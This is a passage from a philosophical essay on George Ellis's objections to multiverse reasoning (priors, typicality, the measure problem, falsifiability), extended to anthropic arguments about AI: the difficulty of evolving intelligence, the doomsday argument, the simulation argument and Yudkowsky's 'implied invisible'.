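The comparison also helps with Ellis's complaint that people can choose the threshold for rejecting a multiverse "according to taste". Carr replied in 2008 that a single observation can still refute a multiverse theory at a stated confidence level, and that statistical predictions count as science. Ellis is right that people have to choose the level. Someone with a 5% threshold would reject the model that gave 0.5%, while someone who used the particle physicists' threshold for a discovery, about one in three million, would not. Comparing explanations doesn't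 need a threshold, but it requires priors, which are also partly a matter of judgement.

Ian Hacking and Roger White raised a different objection, which philosophers call the "this universe" objection. They argue that the existence of other universes does not make it more likely that this particular universe permits life, just as other people's dice rolls do not make your own double six more likely. The objection matters most when comparing a multiverse with pure chance in a single universe. The likelihood of 0.3 in the example is the probability that a typical observer in the multiverse sees a Λ like ours. If we instead had to use the probability that this particular region received such a value, the likelihood would be close to zero.

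Le Bihan, in *Holistic Versus Fragmented Multiverses*, replies that the objection treats our constants as brute facts, independent of everything outside our universe. In scientific multiverse proposals, a common process generates the universes and their constants together. He also cites Neil Manson and Michael Thrush's argument that a universe has its constants essentially, so our universe could not have existed with others. That seems a reasonable answer for eternal inflation, in which there is no region to be assigned a Λ before a bubble forms. But philosophers still dispute the point, and Le Bihan thinks fine-tuning is at most suggestive evidence.

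### Typical observers and the measure problem

The formula for Λ also assumes that we are typical observers. Ellis calls this merely a philosophical presupposition. In Carr's book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that we need an assumption like this to test any theory of a very large universe.

Bostrom's example is the temperature of the microwave background, which astronomers measure as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose a rival theory puts it at 3.1 degrees. In an infinite universe, some observers will seem to measure 2.7 degrees even if the rival theory is true. A few will suffer from illusions, and random processes such as the radiation from black holes will occasionally produce a brain that experiences reading 2.7. Both theories therefore predict with certainty that someone will make our observation, but they differ on how many observers will make it. Our measurement favours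 2.7 degrees if we reason as if we were a random sample of all the observers in some reference class, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption.

Ellis thinks that space is finite, so he could reject the example, but a large enough finite universe would raise the same problem. Bostrom's argument is a good reply to the charge that typicality is an extra assumption made only to support the multiverse, but it helps less in deciding which observers to include. Almost any reasonable choice of observers gives the right answer about the temperature, while the prediction for Λ depends more on the choice.

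In 1995, for example, the astronomer George Efstathiou considered only observers who see a microwave background at the same temperature as ours. According to Barnes and colleagues, he found that if Λ is positive, these observers should expect it to supply about 67% to 90% of the universe's energy density. The measured figure is about 69%. Sorini and colleagues instead count stars from the whole history of each universe, and find that our Λ is very unusual. The two calculations also model galaxies differently, but it still isn't obvious which observers we should compare ourselves with. *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle* (Dàvila, 2026) examines this difficulty in Weinberg's argument.

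A further difficulty is the measure problem. If eternal inflation produces infinitely many universes of each kind, the fraction with a small Λ depends on the order in which we count them. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. But if we keep listing two odd numbers and then one even number, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, only a third are even, although every number still appears exactly once.

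Cosmologists have proposed several rules, called measures, for counting universes, and these can give very different predictions. The causal-patch measure, for example, counts only observers within a single causally connected region. Since a larger Λ shrinks this region, values more than about ten times ours become very unlikely. Without such a rule, values up to 1,000 times ours may be quite acceptable. Barnes and colleagues found that whether their simulations predicted our Λ depended "crucially on the measure". The last column of the table shows how much the choice of measure can matter, since changing it could lower the multiverse's likelihood from 0.3 to 0.01.

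Cosmologists judge proposed measures partly by whether they give sensible values for quantities such as Λ. Ellis's charge of circularity has some force here. If cosmologists choose a measure because it makes our Λ typical, they can't then use our Λ as evidence for the multiverse. Le Bihan hopes that a future theory of quantum gravity will fix the measure, just as a standard rule of quantum mechanics fixes the probabilities of experimental results. The philosopher Simon Friederich, whom Le Bihan quotes, is more pessimistic. He thinks researchers have so much freedom in choosing measures and stand-ins for observers that their predictions are "hopelessly unreliable".

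### Whether a multiverse predicts anything

Ellis also argues that a theory makes no predictions if it allows every outcome. He wrote in 2008 that many multiverse proposals imply that some universes have giraffes and others don't, so seeing a giraffe doesn't help us test those proposals.

Page answers that a multiverse theory can make statistical predictions if it includes a measure. If such a theory predicted that giraffes exist somewhere in the multiverse but that 99.9% of observers live in worlds without them, seeing a giraffe would be evidence against the theory. This answers Ellis in principle, but only for theories that include a measure.

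In his 2017 letter to Inference, Harlow accuses Ellis of confusing a framework with a theory. Classical mechanics is a framework that describes how objects respond to forces. It predicts little until someone specifies the forces, but nobody rejects it for allowing many of them. Harlow considers the multiverse a framework too. He imagines a multiverse theory with no adjustable parameters that correctly predicted all 19 parameters of the standard model of particle physics and the six or seven of the standard model of cosmology. He suspects that even Ellis would have to take that theory seriously.

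Ellis replied that multiverse proposals are too varied to form a framework. He also compared claims about distant regions to geography. Physicists can repeat experiments on electrons because all electrons are alike, but no such experiment can show that a bubble with particular properties lies in a particular direction. This is a fair point about any one bubble, but Weinberg's argument requires only that many regions with different values of Λ exist, not that we know where each one is.

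Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, criticised Carroll in a blog post also titled *Beyond Falsifiability*. He accuses Carroll of attacking a straw man, since the Ellis essay that Carroll cites does not say that unobservable things are irrelevant to science. He objects more seriously to Carroll's claim that the multiverse is scientific but hard to evaluate. Woit says there is no actual theory to evaluate for the string landscape. Physicists lack a measure on the space of possible universes, and they don't even know what that space is. He thinks assuming a flat distribution for Λ merely expresses this ignorance and so cannot provide real evidence for string theory.

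Woit's criticism applies to the Bayesian argument because, without a definite theory, nobody can say whether the multiverse's likelihood should be 0.3 or 0.01. Harlow admits that no multiverse theory yet makes the kind of predictions he imagines. He expects that producing such a theory from string theory would mean solving some of the deepest problems in quantum gravity.

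## Anthropic arguments about AI and how far the objection reaches them

Ellis's 2007 chapter is about cosmology, but some writers on AI also use anthropic reasoning, for example to estimate how hard it is to build an intelligent machine or how long humanity will last. His objection could affect their arguments if they depend on regions that nobody can observe, or if they assume that we are typical of some class of observers.

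### How hard it is for intelligence to evolve

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that a selection effect weakens this argument. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, a scenario they call Hard Intelligence. Everyone able to consider the question would still come from a planet where it evolved, so our own evolution doesn't show that such intelligence evolves easily.

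Progress in AI since 2012 has given more direct evidence of what engineers can build. The selection effect still matters to forecasts that treat the amount of computation performed by evolution on Earth as an upper limit on what human-level AI requires. If evolution succeeded here only through extraordinary luck, repeating its search could take far more computation than this limit.

The selection effect works only if there are enough planets. Suppose, generously, that the observable universe contains 10^24 planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, the chance that even one of them produces intelligence is about 10^-976. If these were the only planets with life, our existence would count overwhelmingly against Hard Intelligence. Intelligence would be likely to arise somewhere only if there were about 10^1000 such planets, which at the same density would fill a region about 10^325 times as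 wide as the observable universe.

Ellis's objection does apply here. These would be ordinary planets with familiar physics, but nobody can observe them, and they would extend far past the 10^100 horizon distances at which Carr estimated that a uniform model stops working. Less extreme versions of the argument need far fewer planets. If one planet in 10^30 produces intelligence, a region 100 times as wide as the observable universe is enough. If one in 10^20 does, about 10,000 civilisations should arise within the observable universe, and the argument relies only on the kind of planets that Ellis uses to explain why the Earth suits life.

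What we can infer from our evolution also depends on which of two rules of anthropic reasoning we use. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate them with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom defends in Carr's book, this makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would have such a low number after heads but only 1% would after tails. Under the rival self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so you would start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, and your low room number would bring the odds back to even.

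The self-indication assumption makes Hard Intelligence extremely improbable, because there would be about 10^1000 times as many observers like us if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under this assumption, someone with evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. They add that anyone who accepts the assumption and gives any nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that such a world is real, which would prove that the universe is infinite without any astronomical observation. Ellis's complaint about philosophical presuppositions seems at least as strong against the self-indication assumption as against the typicality assumption in cosmology.

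Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the details of evolution on Earth matter. The selection effect guarantees that the steps leading to humans happened once, but not that anything similar happened in other lineages. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use, although their last common ancestor with us, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities separately. This is evidence that evolving fairly clever brains from simple nervous systems was not extremely hard. It is weaker evidence about how hard nervous systems themselves were to evolve, because that worm-like ancestor already had one.

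Timing gives further evidence. Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a series of hard steps, each expected to take longer than the whole period in which the planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. If humans appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is

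0.8^*n*.

This probability is 21% for seven steps but only about 1% for twenty, so a history with hundreds of hard steps is very unlikely. The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so even a single step could be almost impossible.

All this evidence comes from Earth, so a lack of causal connection is not a problem. But the inference treats Earth as a random draw from the planets that produced intelligence, so it needs the typicality assumption. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption, the record perhaps moderately supports the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

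### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies the same reasoning to the number of humans who will ever live. Suppose about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you reason as if you were drawn at random from all humans, your chance of having any particular place in the birth order is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Being born at around number 100 billion is therefore 1,000 times more likely if the smaller total is correct. Someone who began 99% confident in the larger total would end up about 91% confident in the smaller one.

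The argument would make any cause of extinction that people already consider plausible, including AI, look more probable than before, but it doesn't identify a particular cause.

The doomsday argument doesn't depend on any region that we cannot observe. The other humans it refers to lived in our past or will live in our future, and the birth of the 201-billionth person would refute the hypothesis that only 200 billion humans will ever live. Ellis's demand for a causal link is therefore no obstacle to the argument, and the dispute is entirely about whether we should treat ourselves as typical of all humans who will ever live.

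These arguments depend heavily on whom we include in the class of observers. In the coin story, Shulman and Bostrom note that if the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number doesn't change the odds. Likewise, someone who compares herself only with people born at about her place in the order has no reason to expect humanity to end early.

AI makes it harder to choose which observers belong in the reference class. The physicist Paul Davies notes in his chapter of Carr's book that observers need not be alive, and that advanced civilisations might create non-living ones. If the class contains only humans, a total of 200 billion humans is compatible with trillions of conscious machines succeeding us. If it also includes the machines, the argument predicts that there will be few of them too.

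The self-indication assumption removes the doomsday conclusion. It makes the larger total 1,000 times as likely before you consider your place in the birth order, which exactly cancels the later factor of 1,000 in favor of the smaller total. Philosophers have repeatedly proposed it for this purpose, but anyone who adopts it must also accept that it makes infinite worlds certain.

### Simulated universes

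Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument starts from the possibility that advanced civilisations could run computer simulations containing conscious people. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand reaches this stage and simulates a million histories like ours. There would then be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and if their populations were similar, about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours would be simulated. The conclusion would not follow if almost no civilisation gained the ability or used it, or if simulated people could not be conscious.

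The simulation argument doesn't require other universes, since it can start from the simulations our descendants might run. If we are simulated, the computer running us lies outside the world we observe but affects every instrument we have. The simulation hypothesis would therefore meet Ellis's causal requirement more fully than even a bubble collision would.

In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, a chapter of Carr's book, the cosmologist John Barrow suggests what traces a simulation might leave. The programmers might save effort by using rules of thumb instead of consistent laws, as film animators do when they draw light reflected from a lake. Their knowledge of physics would probably be incomplete, and small errors would build up until someone corrected them. The inhabitants might then notice sudden glitches or slow drifts in the constants of nature.

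These traces would be hard to interpret. Barrow mentions tantalising evidence that the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has changed by a few parts in a million over the age of the universe, but he also says that string theory's extra dimensions could cause such a change. A confirmed change would therefore have other possible explanations, like the missing sheep in Ellis's story about Scottish leopards.

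Another suggestion is to look for the limits that Alan Turing found in all computers. Nautilus' *Virtual Reality Poses the Same Riddles as the Cosmic Multiverse* suggests that a computer running our universe would be subject to the same rules as our machines. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, answers that even finding physics no computer could reproduce would not rule out a simulation. The universe outside might also have uncomputable physics, and its machines could then simulate ours.

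In a 2012 chapter on multiverses, Ellis rejects the simulation hypothesis, citing Bostrom's paper as an example, and says he is astounded that serious scientists and philosophers can propose it. He considers it technically impracticable, and he argues that human minds depend on bodies and do not work like computer algorithms. He also asks where the computer is, why it doesn't crash every few seconds, and what evidence could prove or disprove its existence. The question about crashes is easy to answer, since nobody inside would notice if the programmers restarted the simulation from a saved state. The claim about minds is more important, because Bostrom's argument fails if a simulated person cannot have experiences. The question about evidence repeats his complaint against the multiverse, though here he cannot base it on the lack of a causal link.

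In *Multiverse Cosmological Models*, Davies uses simulations to argue against the multiverse. He reasons that a vast ensemble of universes will almost inevitably contain civilisations that simulate conscious beings. Simulated worlds will then greatly outnumber real ones, so a randomly chosen observer probably lives in a simulation. But if we live in one, we have no reason to think that the physics we observe holds anywhere else. The multiverse hypothesis depends on extending that physics, so it undermines its own support. Martin Rees agrees with part of this reasoning, saying in Edge's *In the Matrix* that it is a logical consequence of the multiverse that some universes could simulate parts of themselves.

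If Davies is right, people who believe in a multiverse have less reason to trust the physics that led them to it, but this doesn't show that the multiverse is false. Davies says that a single universe with the right technology could simulate a limitless number of others, so the same problem would arise even if ours were the only real universe. His argument also assumes that we are typical observers, and in an infinite ensemble, saying that simulated observers outnumber real ones requires a measure.

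Sean Carroll rejects the simulation argument mainly because it assumes that we are typical observers. In *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), he calls this assumption almost completely unjustified. He accepts it for a group whose members are all basically the same, but not for a varied group when we already know something about our own situation. He cites the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who argue that calling ourselves typical, though it sounds modest, amounts to claiming that typical observers are like us, which we have no way of knowing.

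This objection is strong if the class includes every kind of simulated creature. It seems weaker if we compare ourselves only with simulated people whose experiences exactly match ours, because nothing we know would then distinguish us from them. It is harder to show that such people exist in large numbers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under the self-indication assumption, even a small initial probability that they do can grow into near certainty.

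### Laws that commit us to unobservable things

The extreme version of Hard Intelligence still needs planets far beyond the horizon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defends belief in unobservable things more generally in his 2008 essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines sending a photon into one of the empty regions between clusters of galaxies. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can ever affect us. He argues that we should still believe it exists, because the laws we have already tested imply that it carries on, and supposing that it vanishes would require an extra law of physics.

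Yudkowsky distinguishes the implied invisible, which follows from testable laws, from the additional invisible, which someone adds without such support. For example, an unseen photon continuing on its way is an implied invisible, while a photon hitting a speck of dust for which there is no evidence is an additional one. He also argues that containing more objects doesn't make a theory less plausible. If writing down a theory takes 100 bits, there are about 2^100 others of the same length, so it should start with a probability of roughly 2^-100. A billion more galaxies obeying the same equations don't make the theory longer, unless it has to specify exactly where everything begins.

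The distinction can matter in practice. Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship travelling to a distant supercluster to found a colony that can never send a message back. Anyone deciding whether to launch it for the colonists' sake has to believe that they will still exist after contact becomes impossible.

Yudkowsky's photon example is a good answer to a strict demand for a causal link from the object to an instrument. But Ellis already accepted inferences from well-established laws, which include the laws that govern the photon, so the two largely agree on the principle. Yudkowsky's own rule requires testable laws, so it doesn't answer Ellis's complaint that the physics behind eternal inflation is untested.

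Yudkowsky's argument suggests a more gradual standard than asking whether the laws are established. He says that whatever probability we give the laws carries over to the things they imply. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the right kind of inflation occurred, and that it would certainly produce other regions, should give those regions a probability of at least 30%. Ellis could still say that nobody knows whether the figure should be 30% or 1%.

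The planets that Hard Intelligence needs are a different case from the photon. Well-tested physics does not imply that 10^1000 planets with life exist, because the known laws of gravity allow space to be either finite or infinite, and observations have set only a minimum size for it. The same physics does imply that the spaceship would continue after we lost contact, because we would have seen it leave.
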